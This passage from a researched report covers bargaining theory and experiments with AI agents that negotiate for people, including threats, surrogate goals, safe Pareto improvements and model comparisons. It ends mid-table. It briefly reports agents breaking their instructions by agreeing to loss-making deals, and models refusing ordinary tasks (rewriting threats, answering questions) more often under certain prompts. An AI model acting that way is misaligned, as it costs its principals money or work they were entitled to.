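The rule doesn't always produce an equal split. If the first hot-dog vendor moves first, it goes to the beach and pays the second vendor 20 to take the airport, so they end up with 580 and 100. If the second vendor moves first, it goes to the beach and pays the first vendor 60 to take the airport, which leaves the second with 140. The first vendor then suggests the best joint outcome and keeps the remaining 540. The average payoffs are 560 for the first vendor and 120 for the second.

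| Rule | The matrix | Hot-dog vendors | Row's extra payoff from the harmful button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium fallback | 5, 5 | 440, 240 | 0 to 500, depending on the equilibrium |
| Coco value | 7, 3 | 440, 240 | 500 |
| ROSE value | 5, 5 | 560, 120 | 0 |

The button brings no gain under the ROSE value because it lowers Column's payoff equally whatever Column does. A threat that punishes only some choices can still help the player who makes it. Suppose the second vendor can drive away all the first vendor's customers when both are at the beach, at no cost to itself. This raises the second vendor's ROSE value from 120 to 150 and its coco value from 240 to 320. The ROSE value limits the reward for making a threat more severe, since driving away a fifth of the customers would already have raised it to 150.

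The ROSE value can also underpay someone who helps. If one player can give up 1 so that another gains 3, the helper gets a net payoff of 0 and the other gets 2. If the seller can hand over the item without the buyer's consent and the buyer can only decide what to pay, the price is 60 and the buyer keeps the whole surplus. If both must agree on a price, it is 80, as under Nash's solution. But the outside options then limit what each side can demand, so the seller can still raise the price to 90 by removing the buyer's supplier.

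Because of these weaknesses, designers have no rule that both resists every threat and properly rewards people for helping. Another approach is to give an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that others will target with their threats.

### Paying to improve one's own fallback

Improving a fallback honestly can also waste money. Suppose the seller can spend 5 to find a rival bidder who offers 75 instead of 60, and the buyer can spend 5 to find a shop that charges 85 instead of 100. The table shows each side's gain over its original outside option after paying for any search, with the seller's gain first.

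| | Buyer doesn't search | Buyer searches |
|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't search | 20, 20 | 12.5, 22.5 |
| Seller searches | 22.5, 12.5 | 15, 15 |

Each side does better by searching, whatever the other does. When both search, the price is still 80, but together they have spent 10 of their original surplus of 40.

Marimon and Rendahl (2009), in *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats*, study a similar problem in long partnerships, where partners renegotiate earlier agreements because of competing offers. Partners put effort into unproductive activities to increase their value to outside competitors. For example, an engineer might spend weeks interviewing for jobs she doesn't want because an offer would help her get a raise.

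Some searching is useful. If the seller finds a bidder willing to pay 115, selling to that bidder is better than selling to a buyer who can get the same item elsewhere for 100. A rival offer also protects the seller if the talks fail. Searches are wasteful when they only change how the two sides divide the gains from a deal they would have made anyway.

The outside option principle reduces this waste only for small improvements in the outside option. In the version of the sale where the price is 65, the seller has no reason to pay for a rival offer of 64. The seller would pay up to 10 for a rival offer of 75, compared with 7.5 under Nash's solution.

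## What changes when an agent bargains for someone else

The models so far treat each side as one person who knows what they want and speaks for themselves. With an agent in between, the price can change both because the principal decides in advance what the agent may accept and because the agent knows only what the principal has told it.

### A mandate as a commitment

An agent with limited authority can get a better price than one that is free to agree to any price. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a house worth 20,000 dollars to its buyer. The buyer's board of directors has authorised an agent to pay at most 16,000, and the board can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows all this can only accept 16,000 or lose the sale.

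In the sale, suppose the seller's agent may not accept less than 95. The buyer's alternative is to pay 100 elsewhere, so the buyer pays 95 and the seller gains 35 instead of 20. This works only if the buyer's side can see the mandate and knows that the seller can't revise it in time. Neither condition usually holds for today's AI agents. The buyer's agent sees messages, not the system prompt, so it can't verify a claim like "I'm not authorised to go below 95". A seller with a phone can rewrite the mandate in seconds.

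Schelling notes that an opponent can sometimes undo a commitment by arguing that it doesn't apply. A buyer's agent might offer 95 "including delivery" and persuade the seller's agent that this meets the seller's limit. But a narrow mandate can also protect against threats. If trade negotiators' instructions cover only cheese and cars, the other country gains little by threatening a tariff on something else. Likewise, a buyer has less reason to threaten a bad review if the buyer already knows that the seller's agent can discuss only the price and the pickup.

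Both principals can issue tough mandates. The table gives the seller's gain, then the buyer's, if flexible agents settle at 80.

| | Buyer's agent is flexible | Buyer's agent may pay at most 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is flexible | 20, 20 | 5, 35 |
| Seller's agent must get at least 95 | 35, 5 | 0, 0 |

If one mandate becomes visible before the other side has fixed its own, the other side does best to stay flexible. If both principals choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each issues the tough mandate three times out of four. More than half of the negotiations then fail, and each side gains 8.75 on average instead of 20. Schelling describes the same danger when two letters, each containing a final offer, cross in the post.

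Visible contracts can also help both sides. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that when principals' contracts with their agents are common knowledge, any efficient outcome can become the only equilibrium of the game. For instance, if both principals publicly pay their agents only for a sale at exactly 80, neither agent has a reason to hold out for another price. The result also holds for a price of 61 or 99, so it doesn't predict how the principals will divide the surplus.

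### How much power to give the agent

A principal can also choose an agent whose preferences differ from its own. *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) models two nations that each divide one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both nations, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each nation's principal appoints a citizen to negotiate, and the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution for the two agents' own preferences. A citizen's payoff is the total amount of the public good plus a taste parameter times the logarithm of the nation's private good. The parameter is higher for citizens who care more about the private good.

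In one version, the principals decide what their nations contribute if the talks fail, and in the other, the agents do. The table gives Segendorff's results when both principals have a taste parameter of 0.2.

| Arrangement | Taste parameter of the chosen agents | Each nation's contribution | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
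| Agents negotiate, principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Agents negotiate and decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

An agent who cares little for the public good would contribute little to it if negotiations broke down. That lowers the other agent's disagreement payoff, so appointing such an agent with full powers is a threat in the sense of the previous section. Each principal gains from making this threat, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

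The principals would do better to decide for themselves what happens if talks break down. Yet when Segendorff let them choose how much power to delegate in a companion essay, they gave their agents all of it in equilibrium. He acknowledges that the results depend on the form of the payoffs. The agents also receive a flat wage and act on their own preferences, which fits politicians better than AI agents. Still, a firm that lets its AI agent cancel orders on its own after failed talks has given it the kind of power that hurt the principals in this model.

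### An honest agent with a false limit

Developers may train an agent never to lie, but the agent can only repeat what its principal has told it. If a seller whose lowest acceptable price is 60 tells the agent it is 80, the agent will sincerely tell every buyer that it can't go below 80.

Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 130, the buyer is honest, and the agents settle halfway between the two limits they have been given. A seller whose true limit is 60 gains 12.25 on average by reporting it truthfully. If the seller tells its agent 80 instead, its average gain rises to 16.25, while the buyer's falls from 12.25 to 6.25. Their combined average gain falls by 2 because the agent turns away every buyer with a limit between 60 and 80, who make up two-sevenths of the buyers worth dealing with.

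If a seller lies to its own agent about its limit, the buyer's agent can't detect the lie from the way the seller's agent writes, because the seller's agent has been misled too. An honest agent may give the seller more reason to lie. If the agent had the true limit and answered direct questions truthfully, a buyer could learn the limit by asking, so a seller who expects this will prefer not to give it to the agent.

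The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore still applies, because the principal's limit remains private however honest the agent is.

A principal who lies to its agent also loses the option of backing down. A seller bargaining in person can claim a minimum of 80 and still accept 75 when the buyer gets up to leave, but an agent told that 80 is the minimum treats it as the real limit and lets the buyer go. Similarly, an agent whose principal has overstated its patience may wait longer than the principal can.

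### When the agent has the fallback wrong

A principal who wants to be truthful may still give the agent only a rough idea of their outside option. Suppose a seller's outside option is 60, but after a short interview the agent is equally likely to believe it is 50 or 70. If the buyer's limit is 100, Nash's solution gives a price of 75 or 85, which averages 80, the same price as with accurate information.

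The errors don't cancel out when the buyer's limit is 65. An agent that believes the fallback is 70 walks away from a deal with a surplus of 5. An agent that believes it is 50 sells for 57.5, which is 2.5 less than the rival bidder would have paid. The seller loses 1.25 on average, while an accurate agent would have gained 2.5 by selling at 62.5.

The agent's incentives can also differ from the principal's. Schelling mentions employees whose rewards depend more on reaching an agreement than on its terms. An AI agent would have the same bias if its developer trained it to complete as many deals as possible, and it might accept 62 when the seller would rather wait for 80.

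An agent that can consult its principal can correct such mistakes, but if the other side knows this, it can press the agent to ask for a new limit. A principal who wants the benefit of a fixed mandate must therefore set the fallback correctly at the start.

### Surrogate goals

A mandate can also include surrogate goals, goals that the principal doesn't have. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how to reduce suffering, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year.

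In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice might face the threat "give me money or I'll kill you". She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, just as she might have paid to save her life. But if she refuses and the threatener follows through, Alice stays alive and the only result is a useless platinum sphere.

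In the sale, the buyer's threat of a bad review, which would leave the seller with 30 and cost the buyer 10, brought the price down from 80 to 70. If the seller's agent cares just as much about the buyer burning 10 dollars as about the review, the buyer can threaten to burn the money instead, and the price is still 70. But if the talks fail, the buyer burns the money rather than posting the review, so the seller can still sell to the rival bidder for 60. If the talks fail one time in five, the seller averages 68, compared with 62 under the review threat, and the buyer does no worse.

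The scheme limits only the damage from threats that the threatener carries out, so the seller still loses the 10 that the threat takes off the price. Baumann argues that conceding also has an advantage, because never giving in would hurt threateners and might provoke them to punish whoever adopted that policy.

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the agent really has it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this is hard to achieve if the goal must also leave everyday behavior unchanged, because people infer what others care about from what they do. Alice avoids danger every day, which shows that she wants to live, but nothing she does shows that she has a surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres. She could spend money on preventing them as proof, but this would waste some of what the goal is meant to protect. Baumann hopes that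 developers can build AI systems whose goals outsiders can inspect.

The threatener may also have private information about its own costs. Suppose the review is equally likely to cost the buyer any amount from 0 to 20 dollars, and only the buyer knows the amount. Half of all buyers would find the review cheaper than burning 10 dollars and would keep threatening the review. If the surrogate act costs the buyer nothing, no buyer has a reason to prefer the review, but a costless threat lowers the price to 65 dollars. A seller who makes the surrogate act cheaper therefore deflects more threats but faces stronger ones. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem quantitatively, with private costs that include damage to the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties.

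Another objection is that once a failed negotiation hurts the seller less, the seller would like its agent to refuse more often. A buyer who expects this has a reason to go back to threatening the review, since a refusal would then hurt the seller more. So the seller must commit both to the surrogate goal and to leaving the agent's willingness to give in unchanged. This commitment is easier to make for a single negotiation than over several years in which a firm keeps updating its agents.

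### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer study in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They consider principals who trust their agents' judgement but can't predict how the agents will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that guarantees no principal ends up worse off than under the original instructions, whatever the agents would have done.

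In the main example, two countries claim a desert that contains oil. Each can have an army and either send it to demand the desert or yield and use it only for defence. Each can also go without an army and either send its leader to demand the desert or yield. Having an army is always better than not having one, so the agents will consider only the military options. If both send armies to demand the desert, a devastating war follows.

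The two parliaments can avoid the war by giving their agents new instructions:

1. Each agent must choose between the two options without an army.
2. Each agent must treat the outcome in which both leaders demand the desert as if it were as bad as war.
3. The instructions apply only if the other country gives its agent the same ones.

The agents now face the same choices and incentives as before, under different names. If they would have gone to war in the original game, two leaders now stand in a desert and argue instead. If one country would have yielded, it still yields, and nobody has to estimate how likely war was.

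The argument assumes that removing options that are always worse doesn't change how the agents play, and that the agents play games with the same structure in the same way. An agent that knows the new conflict is harmless might not treat it like a war, so its instructions or rewards have to make the harmless outcome matter to it.

The same method works for the tough mandates in the sale if the principals let their agents choose between tough and flexible. The principals can agree in advance that if both agents insist on their tough limits, the item is still sold at 80, but each agent is rewarded as if the talks had failed. If the agents behave as before, each principal's average gain rises from 8.75 to 20. But a principal gains even more if it can secretly order its agent to be tough every time, so each side must also be able to rule out such orders.

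The two sides could also replace a failed negotiation with a price other than 80. The seller would prefer 95 and the buyer 65, and both prices are safe improvements on no deal. They must therefore bargain over which improvement to choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, 2024) studies players who act through programs and can renegotiate, and proves a limit on the payoff that renegotiation can guarantee them.

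Finding a safe improvement can be hard even when one exists. Under their two assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that grows only as a fixed power of the game's size. The problem becomes easy if the principals can create new options, such as the forced sale at 80, with any feasible payoffs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study a related problem in which someone chooses which of several games other people will play. Suppose one version of Chicken has an extra option that is always worse than another. A second version removes that option, which should not change the outcome. A third version is the second with every payoff *x* changed to 2*x* + 4. By comparing the first version with the second and the second with the third, one can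 conclude that both players do better in the third than in the first, without knowing who will swerve.

Checking whether such a conclusion follows from arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond is co-NP-complete, which is similarly hard. The 2025 paper also proves that under a condition most natural assumptions meet, including the two above, simple rules such as linking comparisons find every safe improvement that follows, and an efficient algorithm can apply these rules.

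*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) analyses safe improvements that rely on easier-to-verify commitments, whose breach the other side can detect by watching the game. One type is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. For example, a buyer might promise never to post a review, and the seller would see any review that broke the promise. Watching the game would not let the seller check a promise that an agent sincerely dislikes burned money.

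### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

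They compared four methods:

- **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, meaning further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones. The researchers trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- **A three-step procedure** used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten text.
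- **A variant of the three-step procedure** used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

In the three-step procedure, the conversation that produces the response never mentions surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that burned money wouldn't harm the user.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. In many cases, even strong models gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to ignore harmless threats and give in to highly effective ones, so the results describe models that had been told how to treat threats.

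The comparison used 20 sampled responses to each threat and measured how often the model gave in. Fine-tuning came closest to the goal, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. This ranking was the same across the models tested. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step procedure gave valid results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the stronger GPT-4.

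To check for side effects, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire, and tested whether the models had become too likely to save it. The table gives the approximate change in how often a model chose the action that saved the money.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in non-threat scenarios, in percentage points |
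|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, answering at once | Poor | More than 10 |
| Single prompt, reasoning first | Poor | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt lowered some scores. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 was unaffected. The single prompt also reduced a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness and made GPT-4 refuse far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it hardly changes the model's other behaviour.

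The models were already old when the study appeared in April 2026, and newer ones may follow a single prompt more reliably. A bigger limitation is that no opponent in these tests chose which threat to make. The study therefore shows that an agent can treat the two threats alike, but it does not show that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one.

The agents were also limited to giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real firm facing a negative advertising campaign could respond with positive advertisements. If the opponent burns 100 dollars instead, the equivalent response is unclear.

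## What deals AI agents reach for their principals

In other experiments, agents have bargained freely over prices and contracts. Researchers who write the payoffs into the prompts can compare each deal with the best one available. Liang and Xu did this in 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. A seller makes a product at a cost of 30 a unit, and a shop can resell it at 60. The shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and they can add messages. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

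An extra unit is worth ordering if the shop has at least an even chance of selling it, so the best order equals the average demand. If demand follows a bell curve with the spread given in the prompts, the surplus from that order is about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low.

### How much value the agents create

In the main part of the experiment, each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu sorted the models into three tiers.

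| Tier | Models | Talks ending in a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Deals that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Overall, 98.9 per cent of the talks ended in a deal, and the agents captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus. Most of the lost surplus came from poor terms in otherwise sensible contracts, such as an order that was too small. Failed talks accounted for about a quarter of it.

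The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to settle, compared with 1.25 for rational negotiators in Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium. Each prompt gave both sides' discount factors, the δ of Rubinstein's model, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 a round. After discounting, the agents kept 66 per cent of the surplus, compared with 96 per cent in the equilibrium. This probably overstates the loss in practice, because a round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. Delay would be expensive for a firm if a person had to approve every counter-offer.

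The loss-making deals are more worrying, because the prompts told the agents to reject them. GPT-4o-mini reached such a deal in 36 per cent of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 per cent, while Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only baseline model that reasons before it answers, did so in 2.9 per cent. In about four-fifths of these deals, the shop's agent overestimated the shop's revenue. For example, the agent for a shop with low demand might order 40 units, expect to earn 40 × 60 = 2,400 and agree to pay 2,300. But demand sometimes falls short of 40, so the shop sells only about 36 units on average and loses about 140. A few lines of code could catch this mistake before the agent signs, and Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models.

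The agreement rate was high partly because Liang and Xu set both outside options to zero and told both sides. Almost any sensible contract was therefore better than no deal, and no agent had to weigh a rival offer. In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 experiment, people with substantial outside options failed to agree much more often.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with people more directly. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. The players take turns proposing swaps, three each, without talking. The researchers paid 216 people according to their gains, then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents.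 A Bayesian agent is a purpose-built program that keeps a probability for each set of values the other players might have, updates those probabilities after every response, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain.

The Bayesian agents captured 74 to 80 per cent of the possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62 per cent and people 59 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 per cent across the versions.

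People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

The group totals don't show how much such generosity can cost a player. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to each of two players, and a blue chip is worth 90 cents to the first and 20 cents to the second. If the first player gives two green chips for the blue one, the first loses 10 cents and the second gains 80. If the first gives only one green chip, the first gains 40 cents and the second gains 30. The group gains 70 cents either way. Qian and colleagues never mixed people, language models and Bayesian agents in one group, so whatever a generous model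 gave away went to another copy of the same model. Against a tougher opponent, the generous model's principal would bear the loss.

### Whether the stronger model gets the better price

Project Deal, the market for employees' belongings, made it possible to measure what a better agent is worth in real prices. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and items. In two of the markets, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a little over 4,000 dollars, and the employees then exchanged the goods. They learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after completing a survey.

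Opus got better prices than Haiku for both sellers and buyers. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus represented the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

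Part of the advantage may come from finding better trading partners instead of bargaining harder with the same ones. If so, Anthropic warns, its price comparison could overstate the effect, because it covers only completed sales. One Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. The Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. In an open market, then, an agent that attracts more bidders also improves its principal's fallback.

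Liang and Xu found the same advantage when they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35 per cent of the surplus and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 38 per cent. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, the GPT-5-mini buyer got 42 per cent and the GPT-5.2 buyer got 52 per cent. When the two models faced each other, GPT-5.2 held out almost half a round longer as the seller than GPT-5-mini did, and earned 931 per contract compared with GPT-5-mini's 680.

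Results for models from different companies were less orderly. When each model bargained against itself, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's Gemini models and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The table gives the buyer's share for every pairing of the three flagships, as reported by Liang and Xu or derived from their averages.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
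|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest buyer across companies because it averaged 67 per cent of the surplus against the other two providers' sellers, while Qwen3-Max averaged 60. But Gemini's average includes talks with the weak Qwen3-Max seller, while Qwen3-Max's average leaves out talks with its own seller. When buying and selling count equally, Gemini comes out ahead of both rivals, with 56 per cent of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59 per cent against Qwen3-Max.

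The differences between companies persisted when Liang and Xu removed the messages and let the agents exchange only numbers, so persuasive writing can't fully explain them. The messages still mattered for some models, such as GPT-5-mini, whose share as a buyer rose from 42 to 51 per cent without them. Liang and Xu could not tell which part of the companies' training produces the differences.

Liang and Xu conclude that a more capable model reliably creates more value but doesn't reliably win a larger share against another company's model. This doesn't necessarily contradict Project Deal, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Anthropic tested a large model against a small one from the same company, and the larger model also won in the one comparison of that type that Liang and Xu made. Their pairings across companies used only flagships, so the results show that models of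 roughly the same rank can bargain very differently, but not how one company's flagship would fare against another's smallest model.

The specific rankings are already out of date. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) lists Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's generally available models in November 2026, so both models in Project Deal are older models. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have also replaced the flagships in Liang and Xu's study, and the two models in the chip game date from May 2024. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares and rankings to change with each release, but they expect the broad patterns to last, including the differences between companies and the concentration of loss-making deals among weaker models.

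### Whether instructions matter

Anthropic had Claude read the employees' interviews from Project Deal and mark who had asked for an aggressive approach. Sellers who had asked for one got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found no significant effect on the sale price or the chance of a sale, and buyers who had asked for an aggressive approach didn't pay less.

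This is weak evidence that instructions make no difference, because the estimates from 69 people are imprecise. Anthropic's figures are consistent with an aggressive seller being anywhere from 8 points less likely to 18 points more likely to make a sale. By comparison, the estimated benefit of having Opus instead of Haiku was less than 7 points. An aggressive buyer might have saved as much as $3 an item, more than a buyer saved by having Opus. The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways.

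A more controlled sequel supports the original conclusion. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a market in which employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each participant chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes, and an agent then traded for them with other people's agents. Anthropic re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did, though this comparison depends on how much the models and the instructions differed.

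Experiments that keep the model fixed show that prompts can matter a great deal. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations; Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812, with 286 prompt writers. The agents haggled over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and negotiated a tenancy and a job offer, where trading concessions across several issues can benefit both sides.

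Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interest). Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in all the exercises, which helped them earn more overall in the tenancy and job negotiations. When they reached a deal, though, they got worse terms than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but created less total value for the two sides.

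The best level of warmth in an agent therefore depends on the principal's outside option. Suppose that in the sale from the opening example a warm agent sells four times out of five at 78, and a cold one sells three times out of five at 84. If the seller has a rival offer of 60, both agents gain 14.4 on average. If the rival offer is 70, the cold agent gains 8.4 and the warm one 6.4. If it is 50, the warm agent gains 22.4 and the cold one 20.4. A seller with a strong fallback loses less when talks fail, so it can do better with a less agreeable agent.

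The winning prompt made the agent analyse its role, the item, an acceptable price range, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before it said anything, and included safeguards against revealing this analysis. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the contest. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for opponents' satisfaction. In Liang and Xu's experiment, even the baseline models, which include GPT-4o-mini, reached a deal 97 per cent of the time. One likely reason for the competition's lower rates is that its standard instructions reminded every agent that it could walk away.

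Prompts had more chance to affect the deals in the competition than in Project Deal. The competitors could practise against other agents and rewrite their prompts for days, with prizes at stake, while Anthropic's employees had only a short interview. Vaccaro and colleagues also chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed instructions more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried. Since every agent used the same model, the experiment can't show whether a better prompt helps more than a better model.

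Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) also kept the model fixed and had people write prompts for the agents negotiating for them. According to Qian and colleagues, results varied more when agents negotiated than when people negotiated with each other directly. Liang and Xu report that the agents inherited and amplified differences between their principals. Anthropic notes some tension with its own result, since Imas and colleagues found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. If that finding holds more widely, delegation won't remove the disadvantage of people who negotiate poorly, because writing the agent's instructions is now part of negotiating.

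### Patience as an instruction

Liang and Xu's agents responded strongly to the discount factors in their prompts. When the seller was patient (0.9) and the buyer was not (0.4), the buyer got 40 per cent of the surplus. When the discount factors were reversed, the buyer got 71 per cent. The buyer's computed equilibrium shares are about 13 and 91 per cent, so the agents' deals shifted in the predicted direction but, like those of people in the laboratory, stayed much closer to an equal split than the equilibrium.

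In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience, model tier, the shop's demand and who makes the opening offer together explain only 15 per cent of the variation in shares. Patience accounts for 90 per cent of that explained variation, and Liang and Xu call it the strongest driver of the split. Their calculation leaves out which company made the model, although the average shares of Qwen and OpenAI buyers differ by about 30 points, as much as those of impatient and patient buyers.

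Unlike an instruction such as "negotiate hard", a prompt that states the principal's patience changes the payoff the agent tries to maximise. Liang and Xu tested when a principal should misstate its patience. They set one side's prompted discount factor to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, kept the other side's at 0.9, and calculated what the principal would earn given its real cost of delay. When the real factor was 0.9, sellers did best on average with an honest prompt for all nine models. When it was 0.7, sellers did best with a prompt that overstated their patience for seven of the nine.

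No simple rule worked for buyers. With a real discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more when the prompt made the buyer seem less patient than it was. GPT-5-mini earned 234 more per contract, which is substantial given a total surplus of about 960 or 2,160. A firm would therefore have to test its own model in its own role before choosing which discount factor to put in the prompt.

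These gains depend on both agents knowing both discount factors, so if a principal overstated its patience, the other side automatically believed it. In an ordinary negotiation, the other side could doubt the claim. Liang and Xu leave open what happens when patience is private, and what happens when both principals choose their prompted patience strategically.

### What the agents didn't know and the principals didn't notice

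An agent with a good model and a good prompt can still make a bad deal if it misunderstands what its principal wants. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with those their agents made after a chat of about five minutes. The agents ordered 61 per cent of pairs of books the same way as the participants did. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 50 per cent. If the swaps on offer resembled those pairs, an agent that accepted every swap it thought its principal would like would be wrong about two times in five.

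Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. Better bargaining alone would not have fixed that. Interviewing owners for longer, or letting agents check with them before a swap, might have helped more.

People in Project Deal did not clearly notice which model had represented them. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be chance.

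Participants also ranked their whole set of purchases and sales from each of the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher. Statistical significance would have required at least 20, so the group was too small to reveal a modest preference. People may also care less about saving 2 or 3 dollars than about whether they got the bike or the ruby.

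Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may lose out without realising it. Its participants could notice this more easily than most people, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. Someone who sends an agent to sell a bike sees a single price and cannot know what a stronger agent would have got. Even so, 46 per cent of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for such a service.

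## How AI agents handle outside options

A principal who sees only the final price can't tell how the agent handled the outside option during the negotiation. Researchers can check this in experiments because they set each agent's private limits and keep the transcripts. They have found four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example in the sale | How researchers measure it |
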